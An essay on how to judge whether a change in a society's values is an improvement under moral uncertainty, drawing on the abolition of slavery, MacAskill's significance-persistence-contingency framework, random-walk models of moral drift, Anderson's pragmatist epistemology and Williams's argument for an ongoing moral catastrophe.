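# Judging whether a change in values is an improvement when we are unsure what is right

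## What it means to score a change in values

A value change is a lasting shift in what a society holds to be good, right or worthy of concern. The abolition of slavery is the most familiar example. The historian Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three quarters of all people alive at the end of the eighteenth century lived in some form of slavery or serfdom, a figure the philosopher William MacAskill repeats in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future (2022). *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that most Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade at all believed it could not be changed. In 1787 a small group of campaigners founded a society to abolish the trade, and Britain did so in 1807. Slavery is now illegal in every country, though it continues in secret.

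Almost everyone today considers the abolition of slavery an improvement. To justify that judgment, we would need historical evidence and predictions about how abolition affected people's lives, how long its effects will last, and whether slavery would have ended anyway. We would also need a standard by which a world without slavery is better, and a reason to trust that standard. Defenders of slavery had standards too. Aristotle wrote that some people are slaves by nature, and Kant made similar claims about Black people and Native Americans. The general problem is how to judge a change in values when we are unsure which values are correct.

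### Two ways to be unsure of the sign

A change has a positive sign if it makes things better and a negative sign if it makes them worse. A person can be unsure of the sign because she lacks facts or because she is unsure what matters.

The British abolitionists lacked facts about what banning the slave trade would do. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown recounts that they expected the end of the trade to start a steady decline of slavery itself. When no such decline followed, they came to fear that Caribbean slaveholders were smuggling people in, and proposed a register of the enslaved population. After that they pressed for gentler treatment, then for gradual emancipation, then for immediate emancipation. They were wrong about how much good the ban would do, but the same kind of ignorance can leave people unsure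 whether a change will do good or harm. In 1807, an abolitionist with no moral doubts could have wondered whether a ban would help the captives or hand them over to smugglers who treated them worse. Better information about ships and plantations would have settled that question.

Eating meat is a case where information may not be enough. Brown compares it with slavery. He thinks people know that eating meat is cruel and carry on because everybody does. Suppose a society gives up meat permanently, and two observers agree about all the effects, including the number of animals no longer on farms, the jobs lost and the price of food. If one thinks animal suffering counts about as much as human suffering and the other thinks it doesn't count at all, the first will see an enormous gain and the second a modest loss. Learning more about farming might not resolve their disagreement.

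One person can also be unsure which of the two observers is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which moral view is correct rather than about the facts. They express it in credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Given the agreed facts, someone with a credence of 0.6 that animals count morally has a credence of 0.6 that giving up meat was a change for the better. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty mix. Whether fish feel pain is a factual question, but the answer affects the sign only for people who think a fish's pain would matter.

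### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, set out a way of estimating how much an event matters over the long run. Their unit is a "feature" of the world, or state of affairs, which can be any source of value or disvalue. A headache qualifies, and so does the future existence of civilisation or the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards. Three quantities then describe an event that brings such a state about:

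- Significance is how much better or worse the state makes the world per unit of time, on average.
- Persistence is how long the state lasts once the event has brought it about.
- Contingency is the share of that duration that would not have occurred without the event.

The value of the event is the product of the three:

value = significance × persistence × contingency

Suppose a campaign causes a change in values that makes the world better by 10 units a century for 20 centuries. Without the campaign, the same change would have come 10 centuries later and ended on the same date. Half of the 20 centuries therefore depend on the campaign, so its contingency is 0.5 and it is worth 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 units. In general, if the state lasts for a time *T* with the event and *T₀* without it, contingency is (*T* − *T₀*)/*T*, and the product reduces to significance × (*T* − *T₀*), which is the value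 per unit of time multiplied by the extra time. The units are arbitrary because we have no way to measure this value directly.

Of the three factors, only the one for how much better or worse the change makes the world can be negative. Persistence is a length of time and contingency is a share between 0 and 1, so neither can fall below zero. If the change in the example makes the world worse by 10 units a century, the campaign is worth −100. Doubling the duration while contingency stays at 0.5 makes the campaign worth 200 if the change is good and −200 if it is bad, so a mistake about the sign is more serious the longer the change lasts.

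The other two factors affect the size of the score, and they can be very hard to estimate even with two centuries of hindsight. Some cases in *What We Owe the Future* are clear. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody but Charlotte Brontë would have written it. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, was probably not, because other hunters would eventually have killed them off. Abolition is much less clear. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nobody can know what would have happened without the antislavery movements, and that he considers the changes of the nineteenth century to have been very unlikely. He was more cautious in Asterisk, where he denied that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable but declined to call it unlikely or highly contingent. The book also reports the historian David Eltis's view that a general trend toward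 liberal thought made abolition very probable.

With the invented figures above, this disagreement could change the campaign's value twentyfold. The campaign is worth 10 units if abolition would otherwise have come one century later (a contingency of 1/20), and 200 if it would never have come (a contingency of 1). Both values are positive because they rest on the assumption that a century without slavery is better than a century with it.

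MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a useful heuristic with a formal theory behind it, and they allow that other frameworks may suit some situations better. Two of its limits are especially relevant to value changes. The first is that significance is an average, so a change that does good for five centuries and harm for the next fifteen gets a single score that doesn't show the reversal. The second is that, as MacAskill remarks in the *End Notes*, the expected value of the product is not the product of the three expected values. He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes, but it can matter a great deal when we don't know whether the change is good or bad. For example, a change might be equally likely to be worth +10 a century for 2 centuries or −10 a century for 20 centuries, perhaps because the people who gain from the bad version would entrench it. Suppose contingency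 is 1 in both cases. The average significance is zero, so multiplying the averages gives zero, but the correct expectation is half of 20 plus half of −200, which is −90.

Lock-in is the extreme case of persistence, in which certain values or institutions have become impossible or very difficult to change. The term applies whether or not the values are good. Writers differ on how strictly to define it. *Value lock-in*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, limits it to cases where the values that determine the long-term future can no longer change at all. MacAskill's usage, as *What is lock in* summarises it, also covers a value system or set of ideologies that takes control of only part of the world and then persists for an extremely long time. His credence that value lock-in will happen at some point, if civilisation lasts long enough, is above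 0.8, and his credence that it will happen this century is above 0.1, though he attaches "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty" to such figures.

### Values before, values after, and neither

None of this explains where the figure for significance comes from. In *Visualizations of the significance*, Jakob (2022) plots the value of the world as a line on a graph that starts at 1 and can fall below 0, and notes that what determines the line's height depends on one's moral beliefs. This causes no trouble for many events, such as a flood, which people consider bad both before and after they live through it. But a value change is difficult to score because it alters the beliefs that people would use to measure it.

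An observer can judge a change in values by the values people held before it, the values they hold after it, or a standard independent of both. Philosophers have studied the conflict between earlier and later values most closely in the lives of individuals. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) argued that the ordinary theory of rational choice suits middle-sized decisions but may fail for very large ones. She describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy. Before the change, as "Old Person", he preferred not to acquire the preferences that he approved of having afterwards, as "New Person". Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking who is posing it and on whose behalf anyone could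 answer it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul later popularised such cases under the name "transformative choices". Oxford University Press (2021) summarises her as arguing that, on certain common assumptions, some of them part of standard decision theory, a person may have no satisfactory reasons for choosing either way. A person can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, points out that someone who resolves in her twenties never to risk a transformative experience will be a different person by middle age as a result, and even less willing to try anything new.

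Simply favouring our present values does not help either. A post from Oxford University Press imagines someone being offered a one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when he turns 80. If he considers only how much he loves the place now, he will pay a high price for something he can expect to value very little by then.

Richard Pettigrew sketches an answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post for Cardiff University's blog Open for Debate. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves and aggregates their values. Future selves get some weight because the decision affects them, and past selves may get some because they made sacrifices for the present one. Pettigrew concedes that this leaves a lot of room in setting the weights. For example, suppose the present self rates becoming a parent at −4 and the later self rates it at +6. Leaving past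 selves aside, if the later self has weight *w* and the present self has weight 1 − *w*, the aggregate is −4(1 − *w*) + 6*w*, or 10*w* − 4. Becoming a parent then counts as a good choice if *w* is above 0.4 and a bad one if it is below, and Pettigrew's principle does not fix *w*.

Pettigrew adds that whole societies face the same problem when they consider how to shape the far future. A Jamaican planter of 1750 would have judged abolition a disaster, an attack on property and on a flourishing trade, but by his descendants' values it was a great good. "The values held before" is ambiguous, though, when applied to a society. Enslaved people did whatever they could to get free, as Brown stressed to 80,000 Hours, so a large part of the population needed no change of values to welcome abolition. Many free people were already uneasy about slavery too. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British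 merchants for it and the British blamed American planters, which makes sense only if both sides thought it was blameworthy. Judging abolition by the principles people professed in 1750 may therefore give a different answer from judging it by the practices they defended.

Neither the earlier values nor the later values work as the only standard for judging a change. If we judge by the earlier values, no change in a society's deepest values can count as an improvement, because the new values are worse by the standard of the old ones wherever the two conflict. If we judge by the later values, any change that wins people over counts as an improvement, including one brought about by propaganda or by silencing everyone who objected. A regime that raised its children to approve of slavery would count as having improved its values. Taking a weighted mix of the two, as Pettigrew does for a person's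 selves at different times, reduces both problems but removes neither. A society raises a further problem, because its earlier and later members are mostly different people. These problems are the main reason to want a standard that depends on neither set of values.

### What "improvement" could mean

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether an independent standard exists. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. On their view, slavery was wrong in 1750 whatever the planters believed, and a society's values improve when they come closer to the moral facts. A realist can still be deeply unsure what those facts are.

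Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. Some think that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Others think that people use moral sentences to state facts but that what they say is never true, and others that moral claims can be true, but only because of somebody's attitudes. For an anti-realist, "improvement" may just mean a move towards values that the speaker shares. It may also mean a move towards idealised values, which a person or society would hold after reflection under good conditions, with better information and time to weigh the arguments. Idealised values give an anti-realist something close to an independent standard, because the values people actually hold before and after a change can both fall short of them. They also let an anti-realist make sense of moral uncertainty, since a person can be unsure what she would value if she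 thought longer and knew more.

On either view, values can improve without the world improving. Brown finds that antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain by the 1780s, but he stresses the wide gap between holding that opinion and acting on it. For a realist, these Britons may already have been nearer the truth than their grandparents. But the enslaved people on the ships gained nothing from the new opinion until some of those who held it acted. Since significance measures the state of the world, the opinion had very little significance before then.

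## What judgements made in hindsight can show

Most people today are as sure that abolition was progress as they are of any moral claim, and nearly as sure that women's suffrage was, and they can give reasons for both. Abolition ended a practice in which owners bought, beat and sold human beings. Women's suffrage gave half the population a say over the laws they lived under. Opponents predicted that family life would collapse, but it did not, and hardly anyone in a country where women vote wants to take the vote away from them. Both changes also seem to belong to a wider pattern. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice*, notes that many cultures once celebrated aggressive war, and that parents still name children after Alexander the Great, who excelled at it. Most cultures now condemn it, along with slavery and genocide.

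The main objection to this confidence is that we are products of the process we are judging. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people will come to agree about ethics, argues that our values come largely from the values around us, so it is trivial that history has moved towards them. Someone who grew up with the warrior ethic of Sparta or the plantation values of Virginia would be just as confident that our culture had gone wrong.

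### How drift can look like progress

Schwitzgebel turns the objection into a model. He imagines 26 questions of value, A to Z, and gives each culture a position between −1 and +1 on each. A society might be at +0.8 on racial equality, treating it as a great good, or at −0.3, holding that people ought to favour their own race. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these positions shift at random over time and there is no moral progress. People endorse whatever values the latest shifts have left them with.

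A simpler version shows why such a history would look like progress to anyone living in it. Take one value and let it move a single unit up or down in each generation, with equal chances and regardless of earlier moves. Write *Xₜ* for its position after *t* generations, and look back from generation 100. The gap between present and past values, *X₁₀₀* − *Xₜ*, is the sum of the 100 − *t* steps in between. Squaring this sum gives two kinds of terms. Each step multiplied by itself equals 1, and each product of two different steps averages zero because the steps are independent. So the expected squared distance equals the number of steps:

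E[(*X₁₀₀* − *Xₜ*)²] = 100 − *t*

The expected squared distance from generation 100's views is 100 at generation 0, 25 at generation 75 and 0 at generation 100. Taking square roots gives typical distances of 10, 5 and 0. A historian in generation 100 therefore finds that her ancestors came steadily closer to her own views, although no step was aimed at them. A historian in generation 200 will find the same steady approach to a different set of views, and will judge generation 100 to be as far from the truth as generation 100 judged generation 0 to be. By the same formula, generation 100's descendants will be at an expected squared distance of 25 from its views after 25 generations and 100 after 100. Judged by those views, a process that looked like improvement up to generation 100 will look like decay afterwards.

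These figures are averages, and a single value may cross its final position many times on the way. With 26 independent values, the fluctuations partly cancel and the approach looks much smoother. The standard deviation of the total squared distance is about 28% of its average, compared with about 140% for a single value. Schwitzgebel's scale, unlike the simple walk, has ends, so over a long enough period the distant past would look equally foreign throughout, and only recent generations would seem to be getting closer.

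An observer would see history approaching her own values whether it was drifting or improving, so she can't use that approach as evidence of improvement. The calculation doesn't tell us whether values really drift. To find out, Schwitzgebel suggests looking for something that the two theories predict differently. If history tends towards a correct value of +0.8, cultures that start near it should stay there or soon return, while cultures that start at −0.6 should slowly move towards it, with some setbacks. Under a random walk, no position should be hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions. One of his readers suggested that a random walk might have momentum, so that a trend that starts by chance tends to continue. Schwitzgebel agrees that this could mislead, which is one reason he would rather compare many cultures than follow one. Nobody has yet made such a comparison over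 the centuries or millennia it would need to cover. Even a clear direction wouldn't show that values were improving, because history might be moving towards whatever values suit capitalism, a possibility Schwitzgebel credits to François Kammerer.

When people look back at how others behaved, however, they mostly see decline. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) combines archival surveys with new studies, covering about 12.5 million respondents. People in at least 60 countries believed that morality was declining, and had done so for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality did not fall over that time. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present and more easily forget bad behaviour from the past. The impression of decline weakened, vanished or reversed when respondents considered people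 they knew well or times before their own birth. Steady ratings could hide a real change in behaviour if people's standards for decent behaviour rose or fell with it. The questions also concerned conduct more than principles, so someone can consistently believe that abolition was progress and that people have become less kind. Still, a person's impression of how morality has changed in her own lifetime seems to be poor evidence of whether it has improved.

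People also underestimate how much their values will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. Some of the gap could come from exaggerated memories, and the study concerned individuals rather than societies. But if generations make the same mistake, each one will mistake its own values for the final ones.

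### Evidence that doesn't start from our own values

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Elizabeth Anderson (2013) asks how we could know, without assuming that our present beliefs are right, that the turn against slavery was a case of moral learning. Her answer, which she puts most directly in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms because they discovered something or corrected a bias, we have some reason to trust the result.

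Discovering that a factual belief was false is the least controversial kind of learning. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were content and better off than "wage slaves" in the North, whose employers could dismiss them in a recession. These are claims about how people lived, and we can check them without any modern moral premise. Michael Dickens, in *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), expects that facts could eventually resolve almost all moral disagreements, but he lists some claims that he can't imagine any investigation supporting or refuting. One is that everyone's experiences matter equally, which he says would have condemned slavery in the 1700s. Correcting factual errors takes away some arguments for slavery, but a planter could have accepted every fact about his slaves' misery and replied that it did not matter much.

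The planter would find a charge of inconsistency harder to dismiss, because it rests on his own principles. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), Michele Moody-Adams argues that progress in moral belief comes mainly from a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, such as justice, and does not require new moral ideas. On her account, reformers show people what their principles already commit them to. Anderson also looks for inconsistency, as a sign of bias. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and abolitionist, wanted women to have equal rights immediately but proposed making most slaves wait decades for freedom, although he thought slavery grievously violated their rights.

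But people can resolve an inconsistency by giving up either of the things that conflict. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina did so in 1848 by telling the Senate that there was no truth in the claim that all men are born free and equal. People who care about animal welfare and eat factory-farmed meat could likewise become consistent by caring less about animals, though Dickens thinks this unlikely. Moody-Adams can answer that Calhoun abandoned equality and did not come to understand it better. That is plausible, but we need some view of what equality requires before we can tell whether someone has understood it better or abandoned it. Thoroughly cruel values could also be perfectly consistent.

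The testimony of people who live under a practice provides evidence that its defenders often lack. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Poor Northern workers also said plainly that they did not want to be slaves. The evidence is strong because fugitives took great risks and people moved in only one direction. It also contradicted something slaveholders had asserted, so they could not dismiss it as irrelevant to their view.

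Testimony is harder to use when the witnesses disagree or cannot speak. Many women campaigned against votes for women. Suffragists could say that a narrow upbringing had shaped those women's opinions, but opponents could say something similar about the suffragists. Slaveholders, who were also affected by abolition, testified against it. Some beings can't give this sort of testimony. According to Forethought's essay, people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't strike or protest. Anderson does have a principle for deciding whose objections count. As a contractualist, she thinks right and wrong depend on rules that everybody could in principle agree to live by. Many people now find this attractive, but Aristotle, who thought some people were natural slaves, would have denied that the enslaved had an equal say in the rules.

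Anderson favours evidence that combines testimony with practical trials. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, she thinks people learn which norms they can live with by trying them out, in what she calls "experiments in living". British abolition is one of her main cases. Argument alone did little to disturb the people who profited from slavery. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a University of Bath blog post, retells her example of John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace", who was deeply religious but captained slave ships without scruple. He came to look back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Campaigners flooded Parliament with petitions and boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution stalled them for a time, but persistent activists at home and resistance by enslaved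 people overseas revived the cause, and Britain abolished slavery itself in 1833 (HistPhil, 2023).

After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour, and in each of them the freed people contested the terms. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that their participation partly corrected racist beliefs about them. It also won them more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted on moral argument alone. She compares this to a double-blind trial, which guards against wishful thinking by keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. Making powerful people answer to those below them guards against a similar bias, and she told the Prindle Institute that this should make us more confident in the conclusions but does not guarantee that they are true. Experiments in living can also fail, so the survival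 of a new norm is some evidence in its favour. For example, a mass movement won the prohibition of alcohol in the United States in 1919, but the country repealed it in 1933.

But somebody has to decide what counts as success. Jamaica's sugar output fell after emancipation, and planters took this as proof that free labour had failed. For people who had left the plantations to farm their own plots, the same figures could be a sign that it was working. Anderson wants everyone affected to help interpret the results, which again assumes that everyone's interpretation deserves consideration. Her method is also harder to check than a medical trial. Researchers can test a blinding procedure on treatments whose effects they already know, but we can't test Anderson's method on abolition, our best-known example of a moral improvement, because the method is supposed to establish that abolition was an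 improvement. The best defence of Anderson is that distrust of self-interest doesn't depend on modern values. Societies with very different moralities have agreed that a man should not judge his own case, so she could have given this reason for discounting the slaveholders' judgement even in 1750. It is weaker support for a general rule about movements from below, since these can be reactionary too, and one history of slavery is a small sample.

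### Agreement between societies

Someone might accept all of this and still doubt that any of our moral starting points are reliable. Sharon Street raises this doubt in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has strongly shaped what humans value, and that moral realists must say how selection relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, our values could match the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists say instead that selection helped our ancestors to perceive moral truths, their explanation has to compete with a simpler one. Parents who felt they ought to care for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct.

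Street's argument casts doubt on the standards people use in hindsight, including the conviction that suffering is bad. But it applies equally to old and new values, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer the values of 1750. It also doesn't rule out all talk of improvement. An anti-realist like Street can still criticise a slaveholder for failing to live by his own values, but she can't claim that abolition brought people closer to a truth that was there all along.

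In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) defends that claim with historical evidence. He argues that sceptics like Street cannot explain why values have become more liberal across human history. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually recognised it. The argument has some appeal, because we would expect natural selection to favour concern for relatives and allies over concern for strangers.

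The strength of the evidence from agreement between societies depends on whether they reached their views separately. Suppose ten societies each choose between two views, and each has a 0.6 chance of picking the correct one if it decides for itself. If all ten independently chose the same view, their agreement would favour that view by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one society decided and made the other nine follow, their agreement would favour it by only 1.5 to 1. And if growing wealth makes every society liberal whether or not liberalism is correct, their agreement is no evidence that it is.

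Many past changes in values involved copying or pressure. Forethought notes that many countries gave up slavery because Britain pushed them to, and that Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. In 1890, the head of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage while the American government was pressing the Church to end it. Even the British campaign against the slave trade arose in circumstances that Brown traces to the American Revolution, so it is hard to treat the campaign as a discovery that any society would have made.

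Whatever movement remains also has rival explanations. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, argues that rising wealth predicts variation in values much better than slow moral learning does. He adds that convergence would mean opinions vary less than they did thousands of years ago, and he is not convinced that they do. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that values seem to have shifted globally towards liberal ones but argues that anti-realism explains the data better than realism does. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes the more modest point that views may converge through causes unrelated to reasoning. A realist therefore needs separate evidence that people converged for the right reasons.

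Huemer could reply that wealth and education might make people better at seeing moral truths, just as they make people better at mathematics. This is possible, and would make the economic explanation compatible with his own. But to confirm it, he would have to show that wealthy societies reason better about morality, and he could not use their liberal conclusions as proof. The history of actual societies also can't show whether different people's values would converge after careful reflection.

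### Progress towards what?

Philosophers who write about moral progress have tried to say what it is without describing a final destination. An older tradition did describe one, with some Enlightenment thinkers seeing history as moving towards human freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* explains that, on the teleological version of this view, freedom is the goal of history itself. On that version, progress is inevitable and there is little for people to do.

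In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a kind of social technology. He argues that early humans invented it because they lived in close groups but often failed to respond to one another's needs, which he calls "altruism failures". A change in ethics is progressive if it helps remedy these failures, much as a change to a tool is progressive if the tool then works better. Abolition easily meets this standard, since slavery is an altruism failure on an enormous scale. We can apply the standard without knowing what a perfect morality would look like, but we do have to decide whose needs count. The original task concerned only members of a small band, and slaveholders could respond well to one another's needs while ignoring those of the people they enslaved. Someone may also ask why the purpose for which our ancestors developed ethics should bind us today.

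Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make more use of ordinary moral judgement. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) they list several types of progress, including better compliance with valid moral norms, better moral reasoning and a more inclusive view of who has moral standing. They also include what they call demoralisation, when people stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest. They draw on evolution to explain how inclusion spreads. Humans can develop either exclusive or inclusive moralities, and they tend towards exclusive ones where outsiders bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food. Safety and prosperity make it easier to care about strangers. This may explain why abolition succeeded when it did, but a morality isn't better just because it grows in safe conditions. Buchanan and Powell's standard for progress is whether the norms are valid,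 which they judge by our best current moral thinking. They call their account provisional and allow that some types on their list may turn out not to be progress. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves them open to the random-walk objection, which they can weaken by exposing bias and error but can't remove.

### Apparent regress

People looking back disapprove of some of the changes that led to the present, so hindsight is not only self-congratulation. Forethought's essay lists changes that a utilitarian, who judges by total wellbeing, might regard as steps backwards. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. The huge rise in imprisonment has caused great suffering. Smaller families might also count as a loss to someone who thinks it good to create additional happy lives. If American women had kept having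 at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the country would now have more than a billion people.

The essay grants that a utilitarian could dispute each of these examples, and other moral views would produce other lists. It also suggests that people underestimate regress because pointing it out often means defending an opinion their society now disapproves of. Saying in public that smaller families were a moral mistake is much harder than saying that abolition was right.

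Factory farming and mass imprisonment differ from the drift in Schwitzgebel's model because they are changes in what people do, which people may have adopted without changing their principles. Many who buy factory-farmed meat say that cruelty to animals is wrong. By their own standard, the treatment of animals has become worse while their values have stayed the same or improved. With smaller families, the norms themselves have changed, and most people who live by the new ones see nothing to regret. A critic of those norms has to defend a moral view that most of her contemporaries reject, as did a person who condemned slavery in 1700.

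## How likely it is that present values contain serious mistakes

Most people who accepted slavery in 1700 did not suspect that later generations would consider it an atrocity. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that we are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe now without recognising it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society. The harm must be closer to death or slavery than to an insult, and his examples involve about a million victims a year or something comparably bad. People can take part while sincerely believing they are doing right, as Williams suspects many crusaders, colonisers and slave-owners did.

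### The record of earlier societies

Williams begins with an inductive argument. Almost every society in history has oppressed people on irrelevant grounds such as race or sex, fought unnecessary wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and most of its members saw little wrong with this. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, but considered themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they didn't realise how much more was needed. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it would be naive to assume such luck.

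This argument judges earlier societies by present values, and hindsight by itself doesn't show that those values are right. But doubting our verdict on the Romans gives us no reason to trust our own values. If the verdict is right, societies can make grave moral mistakes without noticing, and if it is wrong, we are making one ourselves by condemning practices that were acceptable. Williams addresses his argument mainly to fellow realists, but an anti-realist who cares about idealised values should also worry that our practices fall far short of them.

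It is harder to say how strongly the record applies to us. Many societies inherited slavery and male rule from their ancestors or neighbours, so they are not independent cases. Modern democracies also have wide suffrage, a free press and some practice in looking for their own prejudices. These probably help correct some mistakes sooner, but they mostly protect people who can vote and complain, and do much less for animals or future generations.

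### The number of ways to go wrong

Williams's other argument is disjunctive, meaning that it concerns the chance that we are making at least one of many possible mistakes. Even if all of a reader's favourite political causes won, she could still be wrong about who has moral standing, how to punish crime, or what we owe to the poor and to future generations. Williams's example has 15 such issues, with 95% confidence of avoiding grave error on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so the chance of at least one is about 54%. He considers this conservative because a full list of issues would be much longer.

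On many issues a society can go wrong in opposite directions. Williams says that if human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States permits the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what matters and a pig has a hundredth as much as a person, killing a hundred million pigs a year is comparably bad. If neither fetuses nor pigs count, perhaps a million women a year accept life-changing burdens by raising children from accidental pregnancies, because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should. Since opposite errors can't both be real, the chance that one of them is real is slightly higher than if they were independent. If five independent issues each have two opposite possible errors, and each error is 10% likely, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

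The chance of at least one serious error is lower if the errors have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that our society has a general flaw in its moral thinking, such as a habit of ignoring anyone who can't protest. If it has the flaw, each of the ten values has a 46% chance of being gravely wrong, and if not, a 1% chance. Each value still has a 10% chance of error overall, because 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the chance of at least one error falls to about 28%, from 65% if the errors were independent. If the ten errors could only occur together, it would be 10%.

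Correlation leaves the expected number of errors unchanged, at 10 × 0.1 = 1. If there is at least one error, the average number is 1.5 in the independent case, 3.6 in the general-flaw case and 10 if all occur together. Someone who thinks moral errors tend to share a cause should therefore think it less likely that something is wrong, but expect more errors if anything is.

The result also depends on the chance of error we assume for each issue. If it is 1%, the chance of at least one error across ten independent issues is only about 10%. Nobody can measure these chances, but 1% seems too low for questions on which thoughtful people still disagree.

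### What the mistakes might be

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, lists present practices that various moral views regard as catastrophic. It applies "catastrophic" more loosely than Williams does, to any very large loss of value, whether or not many people are to blame.

| Moral view | What its supporters find seriously wrong today |
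|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are eroding |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling and drug use |
| Pro-life ethics | More than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases, and strict immigration rules limit freedom and make the world poorer |
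| Environmentalism | Climate change, ruined ecosystems and the loss of species |
| Communism and some forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and alienated workers |

Forethought also gives factory farming as an example, and suggests that the suffering it causes may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

These views can't all be right, but each implies that something important about the present is wrong. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among five views, no two of which can both be true, and four of them each imply a different grave error. Her credence in each error is 0.2, but her credence that there is some grave error is 0.8, because credences in mutually exclusive views add up. The views in the table overlap, since a cosmopolitan can also be an environmentalist, so adding up credences in them would give too high a total.

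Some of the entries are also not clearly mistakes in values. Hardly anyone thinks it is fine for children to die of preventable diseases, but people may give those deaths too little weight, or give them the right weight and fail to act. Our values are therefore less likely than our practices to contain a grave mistake.

### Why one mistake could cost so much

Forethought proposes a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1:

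value = *x₁* × *x₂* × … × *xₙ*

The factors could be happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free people who were all copies of one another would score well on the first two and badly on the third. Since no factor is greater than 1, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. Forethought gives the example of six factors scoring 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the five good factors to 1 would only bring the product to 0.03, while raising the bad one to 0.9 would bring it to 0.64.

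Forethought then models a future's value as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile, which represents the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

If this model is right, how much a change in one value matters depends on all the others. Raising the bad factor in the example from 0.03 to 0.9 adds 0.61 to the value of the world. If each of the other five factors were 0.5, the same improvement would add less than 0.03.

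The model fails when good things keep their value whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose a country treats its people well and its animals terribly. It seems more natural to say that the people's happiness is as good as ever, and to subtract the animals' suffering from it, than to multiply the two, which would make the happiness almost worthless. With 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, the total would be 6. With 15 units of suffering, it would be −5, but multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result. The model can therefore understate a mistake as well as exaggerate it.

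These results also depend on the assumption that the five factors are independent. They may not be, since a society that reasons well about one issue may reason well about others. If all five rose and fell together, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and the chance of scoring above 0.5 would be about 13% instead of less than 0.1%.

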